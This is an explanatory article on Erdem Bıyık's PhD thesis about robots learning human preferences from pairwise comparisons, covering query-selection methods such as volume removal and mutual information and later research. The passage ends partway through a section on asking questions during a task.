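# Erdem Bıyık's PhD thesis "Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy"

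## What does the thesis set out to do?

*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* is the doctoral thesis that Erdem Bıyık submitted to Stanford University's Department of Electrical Engineering in May 2022. It is about how a robot can learn what a person wants, and it belongs to robot learning, the branch of robotics in which machines learn their behaviour from data. Usually the person shows the robot what to do, but in Bıyık's method the robot shows the person several things it could do and the person picks the best. The experiments range from simulated driving to home robots and a powered leg exoskeleton. Much of the thesis draws on papers Bıyık had already written with collaborators. Dorsa Sadigh supervised the work, and Bıyık was her first doctoral student. Emma Brunskill and Chelsea Finn sat on the committee. Bıyık posted the thesis to the preprint server arXiv in October 2022.

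### Interactive autonomy

Bıyık doesn't formally define "interactive autonomy" in the introduction, but he implies that an autonomous system is interactive when it and the people it works with can learn about, adapt to and influence each other, as members of a sports team do when they train together. He contrasts this with most interactions between people and intelligent machines, which he says go one way, such as when a driver tells a car to park itself or the car warns the driver about the weather.

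Bıyık gives two examples of autonomous systems failing and one of a person succeeding. Price-setting bots on a retail website once drove the price of a book to 23.7 million dollars because none of them modeled how the others would react to a higher price or what a human buyer would pay. Autonomous cars have failed to change lanes because their software did not account for other drivers slowing down when a car noses in front of them. In the third example, a pedestrian sees a cyclist coming along the sidewalk and moves to one side. If the cyclist picks the same side, the pedestrian stops for a second, which signals an intention to stay there and leaves the other side free. The pedestrian guesses the cyclist's goal and adapts to it, then, when their goals clash, acts to change what the cyclist does.

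Sadigh has used the same phrase for her own research, emphasizing how learning and control algorithms can influence humans. An overview of that research, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, cites user studies suggesting that a car can change lanes safely and efficiently if its programming accounts for its interactions with human drivers.

Bıyık divides the problem into two parts. First, the robot models another agent's goals and behaviour from whatever information that agent provides. Then, as it acts, it uses the model to adapt to the agent and influence it. For instance, an autonomous car would adjust its route and driving style to its own driver and to the cars around it. The thesis covers only the first part. Its stated goal is to develop data-efficient methods for learning rewards from people's comparisons, and it includes adaptation and influence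 only as motivation for these methods.

The restriction is easy to miss because the thesis's title covers the whole research programme. Bıyık makes the same distinction in *Learning from Humans for Adaptive Interaction*, a short research statement for a March 2022 conference, and leaves most of the second part to future work. His talks that year were broader in scope. In an Illinois seminar also titled *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) paired reward learning with partner modelling, the ability to anticipate a teammate's next action.

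### The work on influence outside the thesis

*Partner-Aware Algorithms in Decentralized Cooperative Bandit Teams* (Bıyık, Lalitha and colleagues, 2021) studies partner modelling in a very simple setting, a two-agent version of the multi-armed bandit problem. In a multi-armed bandit, an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs it does not know. Here two agents choose at the same time, and the payoff depends on both choices. They cannot talk to each other, and one of them sees the payoffs less reliably.

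A standard algorithm for a single agent scores each option by its average payoff so far plus a bonus that shrinks each time the option is tried, then picks the option with the highest score. If both agents run it over the whole table, each plays its part of the cell it scores highest, and together they can choose a cell that neither intended. In simulation, their regret (the total shortfall against the best cell) grew in proportion to time. To fix this, the worse-informed agent predicts its partner's next move from how often the partner has recently made each move, then picks the best-scoring column in the row it expects. With this change, regret grows only with the logarithm of time, as the researchers proved for a version in which the better-informed agent plays each move twice.

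They also had 58 people stack burgers with a robot, most of them through an online interface. Person and robot each chose one layer without seeing the other's choice, and the robot's sensor missed half of the satisfied customers. Over 20 burgers with each algorithm, the partner-aware robot had an average regret of 2.7 and 13.5 satisfied customers, compared with 3.6 and 12.7 for the ordinary robot. That is less than one extra customer in 20, but people also said they got to stack the burger they wanted more often with the partner-aware robot. The ordinary robot tended to keep choosing its layer for a burger it had rarely tried until the team made it. The proof does not strictly cover this experiment, since a human partner need not follow the algorithm. The robot modeled the person with a tally of recent moves, which did not include what the person wanted.

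Bıyık also studied influence on a larger scale, in traffic. When all drivers take the quickest route, the network as a whole can be much slower than necessary. In *Learning How to Dynamically Route Autonomous Vehicles on Shared Roads*, Lazar, Bıyık and colleagues (2019) let a central planner choose routes for the autonomous cars only. Their routes change the delay on each road, and human drivers then switch to whichever route is now quickest. In simulations of congested networks with simulated human drivers, queues kept growing when every car chose its own quickest route, but a planner trained by trial and error kept them stable.

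*Incentivizing Efficient Equilibria in Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues, 2021), a successor to *The Green Choice* (2019), added a study with real people. In this paper, the planner prices each route on a ride service with autonomous cars so that some riders will accept a slower road for less money. To set the prices well, the planner must know how riders trade time against money. The researchers asked 21 people 40 questions each, and every question offered four roads and the option of walking. From the answers, they fitted a model of each person's preferences and computed prices for five road networks. The same people then chose among the routes at those prices.

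In all five networks, the planner brought average travel time below the best possible outcome for the same amount of traffic when everyone takes the quickest road. In one network the average was 2,090 seconds instead of 4,194, but in two others the gain was only about 5 percent. In a network with relatively short roads, most people decided to walk. Traffic flow there was 1.04 cars per second instead of the predicted 1.66, and profit was 3.85 dollars per second instead of the predicted 11.11. Bıyık and colleagues attributed this to the learned preferences, which had misjudged how likely people were to pick each option. Errors in a preference model lead to errors in any planning that relies on it, which is a good reason to work on the learning first.

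### Trajectories, rewards and demonstrations

To learn what a person wants, a robot needs a form in which to record it. Bıyık takes the form from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can choose actions that earn it the most reward. At each time step *t* the world is in some state *s*, such as the positions and speeds of a robot arm and of the object it is reaching for, and the robot takes an action *a*. State and action together fix the probabilities of the next state. A trajectory, written ξ, is the whole sequence up to a final step *T*:

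ξ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T)

A trajectory is, for example, one complete arm movement or a few seconds of driving. A reward function *R* assigns each trajectory a number for how good the person considers it. Often this number is a sum of rewards collected step by step. Bıyık doesn't require such a sum and defines *R* on whole trajectories, because those are what people will be comparing.

The reward depends on the trajectory through its features, Φ(ξ), a short list of measured properties such as average speed and the smallest distance to another car. For most of the thesis *R* has a known form with unknown parameters *w*, and most of the experiments use a weighted sum:

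R_w(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + w_dΦ_d(ξ)

The weights then represent the person's preferences. A passenger in a hurry puts a large weight on speed and a nervous one puts a large weight on distance, so learning what either of them wants means estimating *w*. The thesis assumes the features are known. A domain expert usually supplies them, so a human still has to specify part of the task.

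Reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function from demonstrations, which are trajectories that a person produces by controlling the robot. It assumes that these demonstrations are near-optimal. Learning the reward function is useful even though the person can already do the task, because the robot can then do it when the person is not there. The same method can infer the aims of nearby drivers, which helps an autonomous car predict them, or a customer's tastes from a browsing history.

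### The case for comparisons

Bıyık starts from the difficulty of writing a reward function by hand. The function has to specify both what the robot should do and how it should do it. Even with a simple weighted sum, a designer would have to decide in advance how much extra speed makes up for a metre less of clearance, and the right answer differs between passengers.

Learning the function from people avoids this, and most research had done so using demonstrations. These are often poor because a robot arm has many joints to coordinate, and most users lack the skill to steer one by remote control. A robot that treats a clumsy demonstration as an expert one will learn the user's mistakes as if they were intended.

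Practice at controlling a robot would not fix every problem with demonstrations. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), which Bıyık co-wrote, people building towers of cups with a robot could choose a stable tower with a guaranteed reward or an unstable one with a higher expected reward. They overwhelmingly chose the stable tower. A robot that modelled them as roughly rational predicted the opposite choice and got in their way. Bıyık counts such biases among the reasons to distrust demonstrations, but the participants were in effect choosing between two options, so the same aversion to risk could also affect comparisons.

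Bıyık notes that people tend to want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do in their own demonstrations, and that they tend to mistake this gentler style for their own. A car that accurately imitated such a driver's demonstrations would therefore drive in a way the driver doesn't want or recognise.

Some people cannot give demonstrations at all. Bıyık points out that people with paralysis, whose mobility leg exoskeletons are built to restore, cannot show the machine how they would like to walk. They can still try two gaits and say which felt more comfortable. This is the hardest case for learning from demonstrations, because a better controller might make a robot arm easier to steer, but these users have no demonstration to improve.

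Comparing trajectories is much easier for a person because the robot produces them. The person only has to judge the results and needs no skill at the controls. In his research statement, Bıyık takes it as a premise, without citing evidence, that people are much better at comparing options than at finding optimal actions or putting a number on success. The thesis's methods allow for errors in these judgements by treating each answer as a noisy sign of the underlying reward.

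Comparisons are easier for people to provide than demonstrations, but they carry less information. A demonstration pairs an action with every state along the way, while a choice between two trajectories has only two possible outcomes and so carries at most one bit. Ten such answers, even if all were correct, could single out one reward function from at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidates. They usually provide less information than that, because the robot learns almost nothing from an answer it could have predicted. Since people's time is limited, the robot has to choose its questions carefully. It can also use demonstrations, since even an imperfect one can provide a rough first estimate, which comparisons then refine.

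Bıyık tries to answer four questions. What other forms of human feedback would let a robot learn reward functions more reliably? How can it learn from several kinds of data at once? What should it do when no single fixed reward function fits, because the answers come from people who want different things or from one person whose wishes change? And how can it learn from little data, since data is so hard to collect? Bıyık takes up the last question in Chapter 4 of the thesis, where he works out how to choose the questions put to people and reports his experiments.

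## Which questions should the robot ask?

To make good use of a person's limited time, Bıyık's robot uses its current belief, the probability distribution over reward weights *w*, to choose each question. It works greedily, asking the question that looks best now, updating its belief and repeating. Planning the whole series of questions in advance, with a follow-up for each possible answer, would be ideal, but that problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. To choose greedily, the robot needs a score for how good a single question is.

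### Volume removal

The dominant score when Bıyık wrote was volume removal, which Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues had applied to reward learning in 2017. The robot assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the trajectory with the highest reward. After the person answers, it multiplies its belief in each *w* by the probability of that answer if *w* were correct. Its beliefs summed to 1 before this step, and now sum to the probability it had assigned to the answer. The volume removed is this drop in the total, before the robot rescales its beliefs.

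Let p_k be the probability, averaged over the belief, that the person picks option *k*. That answer removes a volume of 1 − p_k, so the expected volume removed by a query *Q* is

V(Q) = Σ p_k (1 − p_k) = 1 − Σ p_k²

For two trajectories this equals 2p₁p₂, which is largest when the robot thinks both answers are equally likely. But an answer can be unpredictable simply because the person doesn't care which option they pick.

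Bıyık's Theorem 1 takes this to its extreme: a query that shows the same trajectory several times is a global optimum of volume removal. The proof is short. With *K* options the probabilities sum to 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest, at 1/K, when they are all equal. So V(Q) can never exceed 1 − 1/K. If all *K* trajectories are identical, every person picks each of them with probability 1/K, whatever their weights, and V(Q) reaches that limit exactly. Yet the answer leaves the belief unchanged. (The proof printed in the thesis squares the probabilities before averaging over *w*, which is not quite the quantity the robot maximises, but the theorem holds either way.)

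Suppose the user is equally likely to be either of two people, who would choose trajectory A over trajectory B with probabilities 0.88 and 0.27. Asking the user to compare A and B would help the robot tell the two apart. The robot expects the answer A with probability 0.575, so this question scores 2 × 0.575 × 0.425 = 0.489. Showing A twice is useless but scores 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so a robot using volume removal would do that instead.

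Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in earlier research. Bıyık's explanation is that the search for the best query usually gets stuck at a local optimum, which tends to be a more informative question than the global optimum. A search algorithm that found the global optimum could therefore have made the robot's questions less informative.

Near-duplic"options" are a more common problem than exact duplicates. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. It starts by treating all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. Volume removal splits this range in half, so the robot asks the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would rule out half the range, but hardly anyone could see the difference between the two speeds.

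### Mutual information

Bıyık and colleagues' solution was to score a query by mutual information, the expected fall in the robot's uncertainty about *w*. Writing *H* for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and *q* for the answer:

I(w; q) = H(w) − E_q[H(w | q)]

By Bayes' rule, P(w | q)/P(w) = P(q | w)/P(q). Taking the logarithm of both sides and averaging gives the same quantity in another form:

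I(w; q) = H(q) − E_w[H(q | w)]

Here H(q) is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The term subtracted from it is the person's uncertainty, meaning how unpredictable the answer would be even if the robot knew exactly what the person wanted. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer confidently but the robot can't predict the answer to.

In the two-person example, the robot's uncertainty about the choice between A and B is 0.98 bits. The two people's uncertainties are 0.53 and 0.84 bits. Subtracting their average, 0.68, from the robot's uncertainty gives the query a score of about 0.30 bits. For the identical pair, the robot and the person are both uncertain by one bit, so the score is 0, the lowest possible. Mutual information takes at most a constant factor more computation than volume removal, because both use the same choice probabilities.

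Bıyık compared mutual information with volume removal on four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, driving, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching with the arm of a Fetch mobile robot. He ran each task 100 times with random true weights, letting the robot choose from 500,000 pre-generated pairs. Mutual information raised the alignment score (the cosine similarity between learned and true weights) faster on all four tasks. The simulated people, who answered with some noise, also made fewer mistakes under mutual information, averaging 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers depending on the task, compared with 5.1 to 6.0 under volume removal. Adding an "about equal" option helped volume removal considerably, since identical trajectories are then no longer its best query, but mutual information still did better.

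He then tested the scores with 15 people on the driving and tossing simulations and 12 on a physical Fetch robot. For each task, each person answered 15 questions from each score, in random order and without knowing which score had produced them. They rated the mutual-information questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). In driving and tossing, they also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart with these questions, and they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from them. Bıyık did not ask about the learned behaviour on the physical robot because computing it would have taken too long.

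### What greedy selection can guarantee

A greedy robot might still ask a poor series of questions. Sadigh and colleagues had proved that, for volume removal, a greedy robot given ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best possible strategy removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume. But this doesn't guarantee that the robot learns well, because Theorem 1 shows that removing volume is not the same as learning.

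In 2019 Bıyık and colleagues claimed a similar guarantee for mutual information, arguing that it is submodular, meaning that a question adds less the more questions are already on the list. The thesis no longer makes this claim. Submodularity is enough when the robot fixes its list in advance, but a robot that chooses each question based on earlier answers needs a stronger property, adaptive submodularity, under which no answer can make a later question more valuable than it was at the start. Mutual information lacks this property because an answer may reveal little about the reward itself but show which follow-up would be worth asking. A robot that looks only one step ahead will miss that benefit.

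The same gap affects Bıyık's rule for when to stop. He gives each query a cost, such as the time it takes to answer, and has the robot maximise mutual information minus cost. By Theorem 2, the robot should stop exactly when this difference is negative for even the best query. The proof relies on submodularity. If no question is worth its cost now, later questions on a fixed list will on average provide even less information, so the list as a whole isn't worth its cost either. But a robot that adapts its questions to the answers could sometimes learn enough from two questions to justify their combined cost, even when neither is worth asking alone. The rule worked well in simulation, stopping near the point where total information minus total cost was highest.

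The thesis also includes a method called DemPref, which learns from both demonstrations and comparisons. By Theorem 3, collecting the demonstrations first yields at least as much information as collecting them last. The demonstrations contribute the same amount either way, but a robot that has already seen them can ask about whatever they left unclear. This argument is complete for a single question. For several questions, the proof also requires the series chosen greedily with the demonstrations to be at least as informative as the one chosen without them, which is likely but not certain. In simulations with one demonstration and up to 15 comparisons, putting the demonstration first gave consistently higher alignment scores, though the differences were small.

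The theorem assumes that the robot interprets demonstrations correctly. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies what happens when it does not. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup away from a laptop and forget about the distance to people. The robot then starts with a false belief about how much that distance matters and uses its first questions to correct it. Merker and colleagues still choose queries by mutual information, but they correct the belief first. They keep what the robot learned from the demonstrations about features the person attended to, discard what it learned about neglected features, and push the weights of irrelevant features towards zero.

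Across 20 simulated set-ups, this improved the quality of the behaviour chosen using the learned reward by 13.0 percent on average after five questions, and by 30.8 percent in the best case. In a study with 12 people, correcting the belief and telling people which feature the robot was unsure about both helped. The researchers specified which features had been neglected, so the study did not test whether the robot could identify them itself. Starting with demonstrations still makes sense, but the robot needs a way to identify which parts of them are reliable.

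### Asking in batches

Choosing good questions takes time. In an earlier study that used volume removal with the Fetch robot, people waited about 45 seconds for each question, and several complained. One remedy is to generate questions in batches, so that a person waits only between batches and several people can answer in parallel.

A batch of ten queries needs variety as well as high scores. The robot scores all queries against the same belief, so similar queries get similar scores, and the ten highest-scoring queries are often near-copies of one another. Once the person has answered one, the others add little information. Volume removal, which Bıyık used for these experiments, worsens the problem because it favours pairs of trajectories with almost the same features. To measure variety, Bıyık represents each query by the difference between the features of its two trajectories, and treats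 queries as similar when these differences are close together.

*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) proposed several ways to balance the two. The most successful was successive elimination. The robot starts with the 200 highest-scoring queries and repeatedly discards the lower-scoring of the two most similar ones until ten remain.

The thesis adds a method based on determinantal point processes, probability distributions that favour varied subsets. Let u_i be the score of query *i*, and let S_ij be the similarity of queries *i* and *j*, which is 1 for identical queries and approaches 0 for very different ones. The robot builds a matrix with entries

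L_ij = u_i^γ · S_ij · u_j^γ

and looks for the batch whose part of the matrix has the largest determinant. For a batch of two, the determinant is (u₁u₂)^(2γ) · (1 − S₁₂²). High scores raise it and similarity lowers it, down to zero for duplicates. The exponent γ sets how much scores count relative to variety. Finding the best batch exactly is again NP-hard, so the robot adds one query at a time, always the one that gives the largest determinant.

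Bıyık measured the average number of seconds needed to generate one query, with batches of ten:

| Task | One at a time | Determinantal point process | Successive elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Tossing | 149.3 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| Lunar lander | 177.4 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Mountain car | 96.4 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Swimmer | 188.9 | 10.8 | 4.1 |

Batching accounts for only part of this gain. The one-at-a-time method searched the continuous space of trajectories for every query, while the batch methods chose from 500,000 pre-generated pairs. A robot choosing single queries from the same pool would also have been faster than the first column shows.

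In a separate comparison of the batch methods on four tasks, the determinantal point process learned most accurately, except on the linear system, where successive elimination matched it. But it is slower, and someone has to tune γ and the similarity measure in advance. Bıyık therefore used successive elimination to test how much batching reduces accuracy. On the linear system, it needed more questions than the one-at-a-time method to reach the same alignment score, as expected, because nine of every ten questions are chosen without the latest answers. On the lunar lander and tossing tasks, however, the one-at-a-time method did poorly. Bıyık suspects that its search got stuck or that it ran into the known flaw of volume removal. The loss of accuracy is therefore clear only on the linear system, the simplest task. On the other five tasks, successive elimination did much better when the methods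 were compared by computing time instead of number of questions.

Batches also have a guarantee, but a weak one. Both methods always keep the highest-scoring query, so a batch of ten removes at least as much volume as that query would alone. The proof leaves out whatever the other nine remove, so it allows for ten times as many questions as asking one at a time. In practice, the other nine helped considerably. When ten people answered 150 questions each on driving and on tossing, the robot needed about 70 to learn safe, sensible driving and about 100 to get reasonable results in tossing.

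### Does every weight matter?

The thesis also tests max-regret selection, a method from Nils Wilde and colleagues. The robot looks for two plausible reward functions such that acting on one when the other is true would lose the most reward, then shows the person the best trajectory under each. In a simulated driving task where people answered by moving a slider to show how strongly they preferred one trajectory to the other, the method reached an alignment score of 0.76 after 20 questions, compared with 0.75 for random questions and 0.86 for mutual information. Yet the learned behaviour was as good as with mutual information, and essentially optimal in both cases, even though the robot had not learned the weights very precisely.

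*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024), which Bıyık co-authored, uses this kind of result to make a general objection to mutual information. A robot that chooses questions by mutual information tries to learn every weight precisely, but many different weights can produce the same behaviour, and some weights matter only for a few unusual trajectories. Questions that distinguish between such weights are wasted. Max-regret selection avoids some of this waste, but it requires the robot to compute the best trajectory for any reward function, which is often impractical.

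Their alternative lets the designer choose a function *f* that measures how alike two reward functions are in the respects that matter, such as how they rank trajectories. Ideally the robot would ask whatever brings its learned reward closest to the true one under *f*. Since it doesn't know the true reward, it asks whatever is expected to make the reward functions it still considers plausible agree with each other. With *w* and *w′* drawn independently from the current belief, it picks the query that maximises

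Σ_q E_{w,w′}[P(q | w) · P(q | w′) · f(w, w′)] / E_w[P(q | w)]

Each term covers one possible answer, and weights count for more if they make that answer likely. Once all plausible rewards agree under *f*, further questions have no value, even if the weights remain uncertain. Mutual information is a special case in which *f* is the logarithm of the updated belief in *w*. For some choices of *f*, the objective is adaptively submodular, which guarantees the greedy robot at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible improvement. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that common scores in reward learning don't meet this condition.

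The researchers tested the method on three problems, each time learning a reward in one setting and using it in another. One problem used synthetic data with 15 features. In another, a simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient, and the researchers applied the reward to a different model of arm. In the third, they learned a standard of writing quality from comments on a Reddit forum about veterinary questions and applied it to a forum about philosophy. The method beat mutual information on all three, by up to 85 percent.

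All the answers came from simulated people, and every experiment involved a change of setting. The new method can use examples from the setting where the reward will be used, while mutual information does not. This helps when a designer has such examples, but the results are weaker evidence about a robot that learns and works in the same setting.

Ellis and colleagues left open how to extend their approach to reward functions with very many parameters, such as neural networks. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) offers one way to make such models manageable. An initial round of training identifies a few directions in which the parameters vary most, and the learner then keeps a belief over only those directions and uses it to choose queries. For language models, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*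 (2025) describes a selection rule that can be adjusted to favor either comparisons between strong candidate answers or comparisons whose outcome is most uncertain. When set to fully favor strong answers, the rule focuses its questions on good answers instead of on the whole reward function, much as max-regret selection does.

Other researchers have kept mutual information and changed what the robot can ask about. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) argue that existing methods often miss informative queries in long tasks such as delivery routing. Their robot generates new environments and finds the best route in each under several plausible rewards, which gives it more varied trajectories to compare. A later version, *CRED* (2026), still uses mutual information as the score because it directly measures how much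 an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights.

Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, found a case where mutual information is not the best way to choose questions. They simulated 30 users of an assistive device such as an exoskeleton, where the robot has to learn how settings affect the person's body as well as learning the reward. Their method scores each question by how much it would reduce uncertainty across a region of settings where the person's preference is still unclear. It needed 413 questions to predict preferences with 10 percent error, compared with 563 for mutual information and 958 for random choice. Mutual information lost its advantage as the number of outcomes the person might care about grew, and at the highest number tested it needed more questions than random choice. Park and Collins think it tended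 to pick questions from regions with so little data that plausible rewards gave different predictions only because they extrapolated differently.

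## What did the thesis leave open, and what has happened since?

Bıyık ends the thesis with a four-page chapter on what its methods can't yet do. He separates limits on learning (what the robot can infer from people's answers) from limits on active querying (how it chooses its questions). He adds that both are limited because his robots learn only from comparisons, sometimes together with demonstrations, while people who work together also rely on speech, gestures, gaze and facial expressions.

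The chapter covers most of the weaknesses a reader would notice in the earlier chapters, including the hand-chosen features, the simple reward functions and the assumed model of human error. It does not mention that the user studies were small. The experiments on choosing questions had 10 to 15 participants each, too few to show much about how people differ in the mistakes they make.

### More complex rewards

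Most of the thesis's reward functions have only a few parameters, because the robot tracks a probability distribution over all their possible values, and the computation becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. The thesis also uses a Gaussian process, which has no fixed formula and estimates the reward of a new trajectory from similar ones the person has already judged. It can represent more complicated preferences, but it needs more data with every added feature and gets harder to fit as the data accumulate. Bıyık writes that many robots may need neural networks instead. Other researchers had already trained neural networks on comparisons, but their methods often didn't provide the reliable measure of uncertainty that a robot needs to choose useful questions.

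*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, which Bıyık wrote with Yutai Zhou, addresses this problem. They estimate the network's parameters much as a navigation system estimates a vehicle's position from noisy measurements, with each answer serving as one measurement. The method they use, the extended Kalman filter, stores a best estimate and a matrix of uncertainties with one entry for every pair of parameters. Their standard network has 64 × 64 = 4,096 connections between its two hidden layers, and a matrix for those alone would need almost 17 million entries. Zhou and Bıyık instead let the parameters vary in only 200 directions, which reduces the matrix to 40,000 entries.

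They tested the method on 12 simulated tasks, including running, twirling a pen and navigating mazes, with 60 questions per task. Overall, it predicted new answers at least as well as four other ways of tracking uncertainty. It also trained about five times as fast as an ensemble, a common approach that trains several networks separately and measures how much they disagree. It is faster because it updates its belief using only the latest answer, while the other methods go back over every earlier answer. The main experiments used computer-generated answers instead of answers from people.

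If the expert who chooses the features by hand omits one that matters to the user, the robot can't learn to take it into account, no matter how many questions it asks. Bıyık had tried discovering new features from comparisons, but he still had to start from a hand-made list, and he recommends research on learning features from data. Zhou and Bıyık's network takes the robot's state as its input, so nobody has to list features by hand.

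*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), which Bıyık helped supervise, learns a reward model from video instead. The model builds on one already trained on images and text. Given a video of a robot and a written instruction, it estimates at each frame how far the task has progressed. During training, it also learns to predict which of two videos shows the robot carrying out the instruction better.

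The training data contain over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. Nobody had to label the comparisons by hand, because Liang and colleagues built each one with a known answer. They ranked a successful attempt above a failed one, a video of the requested task above a video of another task, and a video played forwards above one played partly backwards, in which the robot appears to undo its work.

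Liang and colleagues scored, from −1 to 1, how well the model's rewards ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. In scenes from outside the training data, a model trained only to estimate progress scored 0.31. Adding the comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and including failed attempts among them raised it to 0.64. If there are no ties, 0.64 means ordering about 82 percent of pairs correctly. A physical arm that practised with the model's rewards went from 20 to 85 percent success on one task within 45 minutes, compared with 55 percent using an earlier general reward model.

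Robometer uses comparisons on a far larger scale than the thesis, but it leaves out personal preference. People agree that dropping a marker is worse than putting it in its holder, whereas the thesis is about choices people disagree on, such as how fast a car should drive. A model of task progress could spare users from teaching a robot the basics, and a few comparisons might then teach it their own tastes, but Liang and colleagues did not test this.

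### Errors that more answers don't fix

Every model of human answers in the thesis assumes that a person's most likely answer is the one that matches their true preference, so collecting more answers will outweigh occasional mistakes. Bıyık points out that this assumption is often false. He cites his own finding that people consistently act suboptimally when risk is involved, even with only two options, and calls for models that account for this.

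A mistaken belief about the world can also cause consistent errors. For example, someone who wrongly thinks a patch of floor is slippery may prefer the robot to go around it. A robot that does not account for this mistake will infer that the person likes detours, and each further answer will make it more confident.

Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether such beliefs shape feedback. In a randomised trial, they gave 211 people an understanding of how a simple grid world worked, then changed that understanding with written instructions. The participants' beliefs influenced their pairwise comparisons, their corrections to a trajectory and their decisions to switch the robot off, so changing the form of feedback is unlikely to remove the problem. A robot would also need some model of what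 the person believes. The effect may be smaller when people watch a complete movement by a real arm or car, since they can see how it ends.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes the opposite approach by trying to bring people's answers closer to the model that the learner assumes. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, learns a reward from people's judgements and then trains behaviour to earn it.) In one of its randomised experiments, people see extra information about each piece of behaviour while they compare, such as how far it falls short of the best possible. Calculating this requires the true reward, which a real robot doesn't have, so the experiment can test whether people's answers can be influenced this way, but a robot couldn't use the method as it stands.

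Answers can also look inconsistent because they come from people who want different things. The thesis handles this with multimodal rewards, which are mixtures of several distinct reward functions, but this requires fixing the number of functions in advance. Bıyık thinks this might be reasonable for data from several people but is unrealistic for one person whose wishes change. He suggests trying different numbers and keeping the simplest model that works reasonably well. But the robot could then no longer choose its questions actively, because his method for doing so needs a fixed number.

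The newer work on neural networks does not solve this. Zhou and Bıyık's filter can learn complex rewards, but it keeps a belief with a single peak, so it suits only one person. When they used labels from crowdsourced annotators, none of the five methods they compared predicted the answers well, which they attribute to differences between the annotators. They suggest using a filter that tracks many candidate rewards at once, though that could be slower. For now, the thesis's multimodal methods can represent disagreement, but only with simple rewards.

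### Feedback in words

In the thesis, people can give feedback with a slider that shows how strongly they prefer one trajectory to another. Bıyık expects the slider to be hard to extend to more than two trajectories. With three, a person could pick a point on a plane, and its distance from each corner would show how much they like each option, but larger sets would need increasingly complex interfaces. He suggests that people might instead comment on particular segments of a trajectory or parts of the space around the robot.

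Language lets people say what they want changed. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) had people watch one trajectory and say how it should differ, for example by moving farther from the stove. The robot learns to represent trajectories and sentences as vectors in the same space, using pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence describing how the second differs from the first. Training adjusts the vectors so that the vector ψ for a sentence such as "move faster" points in the same direction as φ_B − φ_A, the difference between the vectors of the second and first trajectories.

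When a person makes that remark about a trajectory at φ, the robot assumes that they would prefer an imaginary trajectory at φ + ψ, and learns from this as it would from an ordinary comparison. Someone who asks for more speed probably cares more about speed than about the height of the arm, so the robot also assumes that they would prefer the trajectory at φ + ψ to those that other remarks they could have made would lead to.

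Yang and colleagues tried this with 10 people and a robot arm that had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Each person gave 20 answers in words and 20 by comparison. Answers in words took 11.3 percent less time, including the typing, and people's average ratings of the method were 23.9 percent higher. Nine people found language time-efficient, while only one found comparisons time-efficient. But more people found comparisons convenient (eight, versus six for language), perhaps because picking a video takes less effort than composing a sentence.

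When the language method was tested against comparisons, the robot picked trajectories at random in both conditions, whereas the thesis recommends choosing them by mutual information. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, used mutual information to choose trajectories for the language method. In a further study with 10 people, this raised ratings by 8.31 percent on average over random selection. Their simulations did not include actively chosen comparisons, so it remains unclear how much of the language method's advantage would remain if comparisons were also chosen by mutual information.

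The language method also requires preparation. For the kitchen task, the researchers recorded 321 trajectories and based the training sentences on three features: the arm's speed, its distance from the pan and its success with the spoon. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can only handle feedback about objects in its training data. Hand-chosen features therefore still limit what the robot can understand, although they no longer appear in the reward function.

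The best form of feedback may depend on the task. In the simulations in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), some forms led to behaviour as good as an expert's in three environments, but in other environments the results were much worse than those from training on the true reward. Moderate noise in the feedback sometimes improved the robot's behaviour, especially with corrections, even though it made the learned reward less accurate.

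### Asking during the task

Bıyık's main concern about active querying is that all his methods assume a separate training phase, in which the robot can show people bad trajectories just to learn from their answers. A robot that asks questions while it works must also decide when an interruption is worthwhile.

Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, base this decision on the expected value of information, the amount by which an answer should improve what the robot does next. Let Q(s, a; w) be the future reward of taking action *a* in state *s* for a person with preferences *w*, and let p_k be the probability of answer *k*. The value of a question is

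EVOI = Σ_k p_k · max_a E[Q(s, a; w) | answer k] − max_a E[Q(s, a; w)]

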